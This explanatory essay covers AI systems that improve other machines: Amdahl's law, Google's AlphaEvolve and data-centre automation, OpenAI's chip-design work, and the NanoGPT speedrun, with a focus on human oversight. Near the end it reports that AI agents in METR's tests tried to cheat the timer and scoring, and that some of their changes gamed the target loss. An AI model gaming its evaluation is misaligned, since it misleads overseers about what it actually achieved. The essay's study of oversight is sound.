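# Machines that improve other machines, and whether people keep the work of oversight, repair and design

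## How machines improve other machines, and the jobs this leaves to people

Computers now do much of the work of running and improving other computers. In large data centres, software assigns each job to a machine, tunes the cooling and rewrites slow code for the chips. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), AI models write code for their successors and run many of the experiments used to develop them. Engineers once did all of this by hand and still do a good part of it. The main questions are whether machines that run and improve other machines can keep producing gains in efficiency, and whether people are still needed to design the monitoring, fix what fails and invent new systems.

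### Four programs, one on top of another

A company might run a program that answers questions from users. A second program, a scheduler, picks the computer that handles each request, so that fewer computers sit idle. A third writes faster code for the chips that run the first two. A fourth produces variants of the third, tests each one and keeps whichever writes the fastest code. Each program, together with the one thing it is meant to do or improve, is a layer. The four layers form a stack, in which every layer above the first makes something below it cheaper, faster or better.

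In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, developed terms for such layers in organisations. As he explained in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002), an organisation's A activity is its ordinary work, its B activity is improving how it does that work, and its C activity is improving how it improves. *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, a guide from the Doug Engelbart Institute, gives producing a new plane as an example of A. Adopting a better tool for coordinating the designers would then be B, and finding a quicker way to choose and test such tools would be C. In the stack, answering users is A, the scheduler and the code-writer do B, and the fourth program does C.

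Engelbart expected the returns on B to diminish eventually. He argued that money spent on C would raise the yield of all later B work, and so the yield of A, and he compared the result to a compound return on investment. He supported this with examples, such as the fairly small US defence spending that led to the internet, but gave no measurements, so for machines it remains a hypothesis to test against data. He also assumed that people would do the improving. He used "automation" for computers that work independently of people and "augmentation" for computers that extend what people can do, as a bulldozer extends digging.

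In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would not need to invent anything else, provided they could keep the first such machine under control.

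Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything. But a stack of programs that improve other programs can exist long before that, with each program good at one narrow task. What people have to add then matters a great deal.

### Oversight, repair and invention

Suppose the stack runs well for a month and then users start to get garbled answers. People then have three jobs to do, and a machine could take over one of them without taking over the others.

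Oversight means deciding what to watch in a machine's work, watching it, and being able to stop it. A program can track an error rate around the clock, but only after someone has decided that errors, as well as speed, are worth tracking. Repair means finding the cause of a failure and restoring correct operation. Here the fault may lie in the chip code, in the program that wrote it, or in a search that selected a fast but wrong variant, so every extra layer adds a place to look. Invention means choosing new goals and creating new kinds of system. Someone at the company might conclude that it should stop answering from a distant data centre and build a model small enough to run on a phone. The fourth program will never reach that conclusion, because it only compares code-writers. Engelbart, drawing on the business scholar Clayton Christensen, illustrated the difference by saying that continuous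 improvement makes tricycles more comfortable and more affordable but never leads to a bicycle.

People can also supervise the work more or less closely. An engineer might approve every step, reading each new piece of chip code before it goes live, but then the machines spend much of their time waiting. The engineer might instead handle only exceptions, letting code that passes the automatic tests go live unread and stepping in when an alarm sounds. This saves most of the labour but leaves the person with the hardest cases and little practice, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed of automated plants in the 1980s. Or a person might set the goal, such as cutting the cost of each answer by a fifth, and leave everything else to the programs, but then nobody checks the later work and could catch a badly chosen goal.

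*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) similarly sorts 1,250 research papers by whether a person reviews each change, audits the results of an automatic check and controls what gets deployed, or has no part in the checking. Nearly all the papers study the second arrangement. The count covers only published research, however, and Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that outsiders see the most advanced work inside AI companies only as far as the companies publish it.

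The middle arrangement depends on its evaluator, the test or measure that decides whether a proposed change counts as an improvement. For chip code, the evaluator simply checks that the new code gives the same results as the old and takes less time. Other work lacks such a firm test. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own output, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is stronger. They also point out that choosing what deserves evaluation comes before any evaluator.

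Salvaggio (2026) also argues, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that AI models owe much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on problems whose answers a program can check. This progress doesn't show that they have advanced in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. The warning is fair, but there is still a lot that AI models could improve, because a program can check much of the work of making computers cheaper to run.

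Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, measures how necessary people are by imagining them removed and asking how far output would fall. In every major sector of the economy, the answer has always been 100%, because even ploughs and combine harvesters produce nothing without people to work them. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which output would fall by less than 100%, when machines could barely keep going alone. Cotra sets a much higher bar for full automation of AI research: the leading AI company could fire its whole technical staff and its rate of technical progress would drop by less than 25%, a threshold that Cotra admits is fairly arbitrary.

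### How gains multiply, and what caps them

Gains from separate layers multiply. If the scheduler lets the company's computers handle 10% more requests, faster chip code adds 20%, and the search for better code-writers adds 1%, the company can handle 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.01 = 1.33 times as many requests, a gain of about 33%. Adding the gains would give 31%. The difference grows with more layers. Ten layers at 20% each would give about 6.2 times the original output, compared with 3 times by addition.

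This works only if each percentage refers to the whole job. If a routine takes a tenth of the running time and becomes 20% faster, the whole job speeds up by about 1.7%.

The general rule bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, was arguing against the idea that many processors side by side would soon replace a single fast one. Part of the load on any computer was what he called data management housekeeping, which seemed to have to run one step after another. He reckoned that this part alone would hold a machine to between five and seven times the speed of purely sequential processing, however many processors shared the rest. Amdahl wrote no equation, and later readers supplied it. If a share p of the work becomes n times as fast and the remainder stays as it was, then

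speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole process 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 3.6 times as fast. Speeding up the same 80% a thousandfold makes it 4.98 times as fast. The overall speedup never passes 5, because the other 20% takes as long as before. That 20% is the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the others become. Amdahl said of removing bottlenecks, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." He added that engineers had historically overcome one after another.

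If machines write and test the company's code while people decide what to build and read the results, the people do the fifth of the work that stays slow. In a note of September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck. He predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He welcomes this because it keeps people in control. In his view, they do not need to take part in every task, as long as the whole process has enough points at which they can oversee it.

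Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed amount of work, but a team with faster machines may take on more. If the team keeps spending a fifth of its hours on the slow part and four fifths on the part that now runs ten times as fast, it gets through 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times as much as before, and this figure rises without limit as the machines improve. This holds only if the slow part takes no longer as output grows. A design brief takes an afternoon to write whether the machines then produce one program or twenty, but reading twenty programs takes twenty times as long as reading one. A team that insists on reading them all is therefore still limited to 5 times its original output, however fast the machines become.

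### Substitutes and complements

Economists analyze the same problem by treating machine work and human work as two inputs. The inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if neither is of much use without the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output.

Take two equally weighted tasks, one done by machines at level M and one by people at level H, and let output be the harmonic mean of the two:

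output = 2 / (1/M + 1/H)

If M and H are both 1, output is 1. Raising the machine input, M, to 10 increases output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 increases output to 1.98. As M grows without limit, 1/M approaches 0 while 1/H stays at 1, so output approaches 2, double its starting value.

The harmonic mean belongs to a family of such formulas. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the family by a parameter ρ, where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The harmonic mean has ρ = −1 and an elasticity of 0.5. At ρ = 0.8 the elasticity is 5, and output is (½M^0.8 + ½H^0.8)^1.25. In the table, the human input stays at 1 while the machine input rises. The last column applies Cotra's test by removing the human input when the machine input is 10.

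| Elasticity | Output at M = 10 | Output at M = 100 | Ceiling | Loss without people, at M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none | 100% |
| 5 | 5.05 | 43.4 | none | 17% |

Enough machine power makes people dispensable if, and only if, the elasticity is above 1. In the bottom row, the loss is already below Cotra's 25%. Much of the disagreement about whether people stay necessary is therefore about the value of this elasticity and whether it stays constant.

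The economists Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 in their model of automation, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The two-task formula treats the list of human tasks as fixed, but if a machine learned to choose the hypothesis, that task would move from H to M and the ceiling on production would rise. Jones expects large gains in growth only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

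### Gains that speed up the next gain

A better scheduler gives the company a one-off gain: if it can handle 10% more requests this month, the increase is still 10% next month. Gains from faster chip code can compound if the search program that helped produce the code runs on the same chips. If one round of search takes ten days and produces code that runs 20% faster, the next round takes 8.3 days, then 6.9, then 5.8. Even an endless series of rounds would fit into 60 days, provided that each further 20% is no harder to find than the last.

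If the loop includes an engineer who needs two days in every round to check the result and choose what to search for next, no round can take less than two days. Improvement still continues at 20% a round, so Amdahl's ceiling limits how fast the rounds can go, but not the total improvement they add up to.

Machines improving other machines without any engineer would be close to what AI researchers now call recursive self-improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 distinguishes this from the more modest AI R&D automation, which is the growing delegation of research work to AI. Agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a terminal, write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. More capable AI can do more research, which can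 produce more capable AI. The primer uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of this loop, with no human intervention.

The institute says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so AI companies have delegated work to AI systems without creating a closed loop. It is uncertain how progress will continue and sees reasons it could slow down as well as speed up. It worries that faster research could outpace the work of measuring what new systems can do and testing safeguards for them. Press coverage places the companies closer to a closed loop. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI say increasingly automated training has brought them close to the threshold. But according to the same report, OpenAI's systems run experiments "as directed by humans", which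 leaves invention, in the sense used here, to people.

Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems mainly by whether they can change the test used to evaluate them. Improvement against a fixed, external test is bounded self-refinement, which tends to converge and which industry already practises. Self-improvement becomes open-ended when the system also rewrites the test. By that standard, the four-program stack would remain bounded even if nobody watched it, as long as it could not change what counts as correct and faster code.

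## Google's data centres: software that tunes cooling, scheduling, chips and training

Google has built a stack of this kind and has published figures for several of its layers. Software adjusts the cooling in its data centres, decides how much memory each job may use, ranks the machines that could run the job, and rewrites code that trains Google's AI models. Nearly all the figures come from Google's own staff, who had reason to report what worked best. But most have a clear baseline, so readers can calculate roughly how much each layer adds.

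### Cooling and memory limits

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that advised data centre operators on how to run the cooling equipment. The operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out by hand. They learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators also found following the advice took too much effort, and asked whether they could have the energy savings without the manual work.

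The 2018 version therefore controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect the cooling's energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and those that violate a list of safety constraints, then picks the remaining actions with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions against a separate set of constraints before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, which returns the cooling to the older hand-written rules.

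Gamble and Gao report that energy used per unit of cooling fell 12% below its level before AI control when the system began controlling cooling directly, and about 30% below it nine months later. They attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. But other changes over those months, such as the engineers' own refinements, could also explain it. The 30% applies only to cooling, so if cooling used a tenth of a data centre's electricity, total use would fall by 3%. Google had limited the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

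People caused the waste of memory and processor capacity in Google's internal cloud. Anyone who submits a job there has to say how much of each it may use. A job that goes over its memory limit may crash, so people ask for far more than they need. Google charged teams for what they reserved, but this had only a limited effect. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that sets the limits from each job's past use. The simpler version gives recent readings the most weight, with a processor reading counting half as much after 12 hours and a memory reading after 48. A more elaborate version runs many variants of this calculation and chooses the one that would have worked best for that job in the past.

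Jobs with manual limits left 46% of their allowance unused, compared with 23% for jobs under Autopilot. A job that needs 54 units would reserve 100 under manual limits and about 70 under Autopilot, a cut of 30%. Autopilot also reduced the number of jobs badly affected by running out of memory by a factor of ten, so it did not save resources simply by allowing more memory failures. However, job owners mostly chose whether to use Autopilot, so part of the difference may come from which jobs they enrolled.

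Job owners were slow to hand control to Autopilot. Google had to show them what it would recommend, move some categories of jobs to it automatically, and let teams add their own methods. By 2020 Autopilot covered over 48% of the resources used across Google's fleet, and Google was about to make it the default while letting owners opt out.

Since then Google has automated more of the scheduling. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes how Google regularly uses an optimisation program, Vizier, to tune the settings of Borg, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. Google also has a simulated copy of Borg, which recreates real clusters from saved records and calculates how much work they would get done under a given scheduling method. Vizier can only change settings that engineers have built into the scheduler, while AlphaEvolve, which Google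 DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite the scheduler's code.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies an evaluator that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in the white paper *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve draws an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
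2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the change and runs the evaluator on the new program.
4. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the cycle starts again.

High-scoring programs reappear in later prompts, so good changes build on one another. The database also keeps programs that differ from the current best, because a search that builds only on the best program can get stuck. In the 2025 version, two of Google's Gemini models wrote the changes. A fast one supplied many ideas, and a slower, more capable one occasionally supplied better ones. Engineers can first screen programs with tests that need little computing, so that only promising ones reach an evaluation that might take 100 hours of computing.

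Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time and running the search on two mathematical problems. The results got worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting programs evolve. Results also got worse on the one problem where they tried using only a small model, so a better Gemini should improve AlphaEvolve. Letting the model revise some of its own instructions helped too, though this is a small step towards a program that rewrites its whole improvement procedure.

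AlphaEvolve works because an automatic evaluator scores the changes its language model proposes, so the system can discard the wrong ones, however many there are. The need for an evaluator is also its main limitation. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve can handle only problems for which someone can devise an automatic test, which excludes work that needs experiments by hand.

### A scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the fleet

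A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. Google calls this idle capacity stranded. AlphaEvolve looked for a rule that would leave less of it, starting from the rule Borg already used to rank machines for each incoming job. It arrived at

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and m is the share of its free memory. Other things being equal, Borg picks the machine with the highest score.

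Suppose a job would take half the free processor capacity and half the free memory on machine A. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B, the job would take half the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. Borg ranks A higher because B's processors would tend to fill up first, leaving memory unused. The difference in scores comes from the last two fractions in the formula, whose sum grows quickly when a job would use one resource much more heavily than the other.

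The evaluator simulated Google's data centres using past records of jobs and machines. Engineers then tested the rule on recent records that the search had not used, and deployed it across the whole fleet. Measurements from the fleet matched the simulation. Compared with the old rule, the new one recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Rzadca and colleagues put a typical Google cluster at about 10,000 machines, so the gain is like adding 70 machines to each cluster. By May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

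Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over a neural network for the ranking partly because it produces ordinary code, which engineers can read, predict and debug. This helps with repair, because an engineer looking for the cause of odd placements can work through the formula with a calculator. The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a poor ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

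### Why a 23% faster kernel cut training time by 1%

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Large matrices don't fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies those. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and many details of the chip. Engineers had either written rules for choosing the size, which took deep expertise, or run a new search whenever the shapes changed.

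AlphaEvolve searched for a better tiling rule, which sets how a matrix multiplication is split into smaller blocks, for an important kernel used in training Gemini. The evaluator timed each candidate on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the rest to test whether the rule worked on other shapes. Candidates could change only the tiling, so a bad one could slow the kernel but not make its results mathematically wrong. The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

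Amdahl's law explains why speeding up the kernel by 23% shortened training by only about 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% as long as before, which saves 18.7% of its running time. If that saving came to 1% of all training time, the kernel must have taken up about 0.01/0.187 = 5.3% of it. The 1% is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

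The saving in engineers' time was much larger than 1%. Novikov and colleagues say that optimising the kernel went from several months of dedicated work to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that the manual work took weeks, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The engineers could then move on to other parts of the training code.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation in most language models, that is used to serve trained models to users on graphics chips (GPUs). The kernel became 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that developers do not normally touch. The evaluator compared the new code's outputs with the original's on random inputs. This test can miss rare errors, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for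 every possible input.

### How small one turn of the loop was

Gemini generated the change that shortened its own training, and it also powers AlphaEvolve, so this gain can compound. But one round of improvement adds very little. Cutting training time by 1% allows about 1.01% more training on the same chips in the same period (1/0.99 = 1.0101). Even if all the capacity recovered by the scheduling rule also went into training, the two gains together would allow only about 1.7% more (1.007 × 1.0101 = 1.017).

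Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve. Suppose each round of feedback takes six months and makes training another 1% more efficient. Efficiency would then double after about 70 rounds, or nearly 35 years. This optimistically assumes that later gains are as easy to find as the first, but AlphaEvolve could also find more than one gain per round. With ten 1% gains per round, efficiency would double in about seven rounds, or three and a half years. The pace therefore depends heavily on how many parts of the training process have a good evaluator, and Novikov and colleagues expect people to set up more of them.

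The loop could also work by making Gemini more capable rather than more efficient. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next models on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that a new Gemini could produce on its own some of the results that the old one needed a long search to find. They expect this would also improve the next AlphaEvolve. The white paper presents this as a plan and reports no results yet.

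### What AlphaEvolve did in the following year

In December 2025 Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected outside customers (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). By May 2026, when Google DeepMind published a progress report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google's engineers regularly used the system to optimise the next generation of TPUs. In two days it had found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of data for quick access, where earlier efforts had taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, it cut by 20% the data written to storage for each piece of data a user saves. It also suggested compiler changes that made software take up nearly 9% less storage.

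These gains are larger than 0.7% or 1%, but each applies to one part of one system, and Google has not published what share of its total costs each part accounts for. The report supports the view that AlphaEvolve can keep finding gains in new places. But Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the report can't show whether the loop through Gemini's own training is speeding up.

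Some customers reported much bigger improvements. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran its models of atomic forces about four times as fast. Google DeepMind picked these examples to promote a product, so they are unlikely to be typical. The gains probably also depend on how much tuning had already been done. Experts had already tuned Gemini's kernel, and a company that has spent less effort on its code has more room to improve. FM Logistic, whose routes were already heavily optimised, improved them by 10.4%.

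### Chip design, the slowest layer

A new scheduling rule can reach a whole fleet of servers soon after testing, but a specialised chip often takes years to design. Engineers spend months of that time rewriting the chip's description in a hardware language such as Verilog, trying to make the circuit smaller and reduce its power use without changing what it does.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve found and removed some unnecessary bits in a circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, inside the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and put the change into an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues add that software tools used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement. So the finished chip may have gained nothing, and the benefit was mostly in making the change earlier. In the 2026 report Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist,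 describes a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit from AlphaEvolve that went into next-generation TPUs, but gives no measurement.

In November 2026 Google's rival OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes work on its own chip, Jalapeño, and with the chipmaker AMD. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the details in *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). OpenAI began using its models on Jalapeño in early 2025, starting with GPT-4o. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the changes together shrank the logic in the chip's vector unit by about 13% and in its matrix unit by about 10%, and tests on the manufactured silicon confirmed the improvements.

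For AMD, the models rewrote the code that describes key blocks of its flagship GPU. Engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily, but some of the new designs did up to 14% better on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD put some of the changes into a chip design it recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions. Blocks of its next flagship processor (CPU) improved by less than 10%. The 14% figure is the best result on individual blocks, although the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, suggests that the whole chip improved by that much. As with Gemini's kernel, improving one part improves the whole by less. If a block covers a fifth of the chip and shrinks by 14%, the chip shrinks by 2.8%.

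OpenAI also says the work achieved in under five months what normally takes about a year, at least 2.4 times the usual pace. This is the company's own estimate, and it covers only one stage of the process. If a chip takes three years in all and this stage takes one of them, cutting the stage to five months shortens the whole project by seven months, making it only 1.24 times as fast.

These chips are also part of a feedback loop. OpenAI plans to use 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and AMD described the partnership in July 2026 as "full-stack co-design". Better chips would make OpenAI's models cheaper to run, and those models could help design the next chips, though each new design still has to be manufactured. OpenAI has also tested its models on designing a complete processor core from a specification, which goes further than improving circuits that engineers have already drawn. If this works well,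 it could shorten the design stage further, but someone would still have to decide what to specify.

### Who chose the problems and who could stop the machines

People chose the problem in every layer, but they approved changes in quite different ways.

| Layer | Who chose the problem | Evaluator | Who approved changes | Who could undo them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Google and DeepMind, with operators asking for direct control | Engineers' model of energy use, within operators' limits | Nobody for each action; software checks it | Operators, at any time |
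| Job limits | Google engineers | Engineers' formula weighing waste against failures | Nobody for each change | Job owners, who could also set bounds |
| Scheduling rule | Google engineers | Engineers' simulator | Engineers, before the rollout | Engineers, by restoring the old rule |
| Gemini kernel | Google engineers | Engineers' timing test on TPUs | Engineers, before deployment | Engineers, by restoring the old rule |
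| TPU circuit | Google engineers | Engineers' tests of area, power and correctness | TPU designers | Designers, until manufacture |
| AMD chip blocks | OpenAI and AMD | Power, performance and area | AMD | AMD, until manufacture |

The scheduling rule and the kernel are ordinary code that engineers can replace, though Novikov and colleagues describe no special off switch for either.

The cooling system can act 288 times a day in each data centre. Operators had wanted to stop approving every action, so they now set the limits and can take over or switch the cooling back to the old rules in the middle of a shift. AlphaEvolve's changes arrive less often and last longer, so a person can check each one properly before it goes live. That check matters most for circuits, because nobody can take a faulty multiplier out of a chip that is already in a data centre.

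Writing the evaluator has become a large part of the human work. When engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption on TPUs, a programmer still had to supply the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A first version of an evaluator can be quick to write. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems in 2025 and says that most of the experiments took hours to set up. But writing an evaluator that rewards what the expert really wants can take far longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out what to ask for. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing early results, and had to adjust the scoring until it led to valid answers.

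The mathematical results also show that AlphaEvolve can do more than tune what people have already built. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of the problems and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method of its kind since 1969 had needed 49. But two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them for AlphaEvolve.

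## The NanoGPT speed contest: do efficiency gains run out or feed further gains?

Google chooses which gains to publish, so we can't tell from its figures how quickly new ones become harder to find. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a fuller history. Since 2024, contestants have raced to train a small language model to a fixed quality on fixed hardware. They publish the code for every record, so anyone can measure how much time each idea saved and estimate how much effort it took.

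### From 45 minutes to under a minute and a half

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets out the rules. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed collection of web text. The model must reach an average loss of 3.28 or lower on text kept out of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and 3.28 means giving the right one a probability of about 3.8%. Contestants can change almost anything else, including the model's structure and its optimiser, the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers during training. Results vary by chance, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average loss really meets the target.

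| Date | Training time | Speed relative to the start | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 | Starting code |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8 | A new optimiser, Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9 | A faster library for attention, the central operation in the model |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15 | Several small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31 | Many small changes |

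Speed doubled about every two months until January 2025. The next doubling took about 14 months, and progress was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth, so the plateau did not mean that the gains had run out.

The early pace came largely from copying. In April 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records set up until March according to where the idea came from and how obvious it was. For most of the first 20 records, contestants took the idea from existing research, directly or with changes. A third of the later records used new inventions. Ideas imported unchanged made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas multiplied that speed by 3, and inventions multiplied it by a further 1.6. So contestants slowed down partly because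 they had used up the known tricks and had to find their own.

Even so, METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup to changes it rates shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released library. But some of the deeper ideas spread beyond the contest. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), says many recent improvements to his training program also came from the speedrun. That program trains a model slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of the difference.

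*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that most of the contest's gains came from needing less computation, and a smaller part from using the chips better. This makes the contest a reasonable small-scale example of progress in training methods. But the model being trained has only 124 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and METR warns that what helps at that size may not help a model a thousand times larger.

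### Four records with an AI agent

Between late 2025 and early 2026, contestants credited an AI agent alongside a person on four records. One agent combined several steps of a calculation into a single kernel, and another improved how a kernel reads memory. A third, called Station, found that the compiled code was ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug people had missed for months. The agent's contribution therefore included some repair as well as tuning.

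METR rated none of the four ideas deep. This is weak evidence that agents can't have deep ideas, because most recent human records weren't deep either, so four random ones might have looked much the same. The people who ran the agents also didn't disclose how much they steered the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing they used.

Agents had done worse in earlier tests. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to make it as fast as the next. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. Later that year, *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) used an evolutionary search modelled on AlphaEvolve. After trying about 900 programs, the search cut the August 2025 record from 175.2 seconds to 172.7, mainly by storing some of the model's numbers less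 precisely. This 1.4% gain was about as large as the typical improvement from a human record at the time.

### What another 1% costs

A fair comparison of agents and people must include what each costs. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget, and the person is above it.

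The measure is based on the assumption that agents start well but run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compares such an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches, and who fills one basket quickly but can't fill a second from the same tree. If an agent's returns stopped falling behind a person's, it would have no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this happened across AI research, the field would count as automated by many definitions.

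To estimate how much human work the gains took, METR interviewed two of the most productive contestants about six of their records. Those records had taken about 142 hours and produced a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the record's code and discussion. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. One contestant spent 20 hours exploring before finding the idea behind a 0.7% gain, then a few more hours tuning it.

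METR then let six AI models work on the March 2026 record for up to five days, spending up to $10,000 on each. The two oldest, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, produced no speedup that was confirmed on re-testing. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

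The figure of $2,500 for each 1% is uncertain, and the horizons depend heavily on it. If people needed only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The comparison also counts the agents' computing costs but leaves out the contestants', which were small. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less, but doubts it would have raised the largest speedup the agents could reach.

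The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. He called one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of feeding text to the chips, the "coolest one", but described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected others as too closely fitted to the target, including one that stopped training the moment the loss first touched 3.28. METR had already moved the timer and the scoring code out of the agents' reach, after they tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task. People still had to protect the evaluation and judge the changes that passed it, even though a stopwatch and a fixed score seem about as firm as an evaluation can be.

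### Newer agents close more of the gap

The AI company Prime Intellect has tested agents on a second track of the contest, where contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps taken to reach the target. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that two agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks. One reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

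The agents did this largely by combining and tuning methods that people had published. When Prime Intellect allowed only new ideas, the agents made no improvement. People also stepped in about 100 times, usually just to check on progress, but sometimes to enforce the rules, restart an agent or steer it away from a method it had fixed on. One early correction mattered a lot because the agents had not understood that they should keep improving on each new record after beating the first target.

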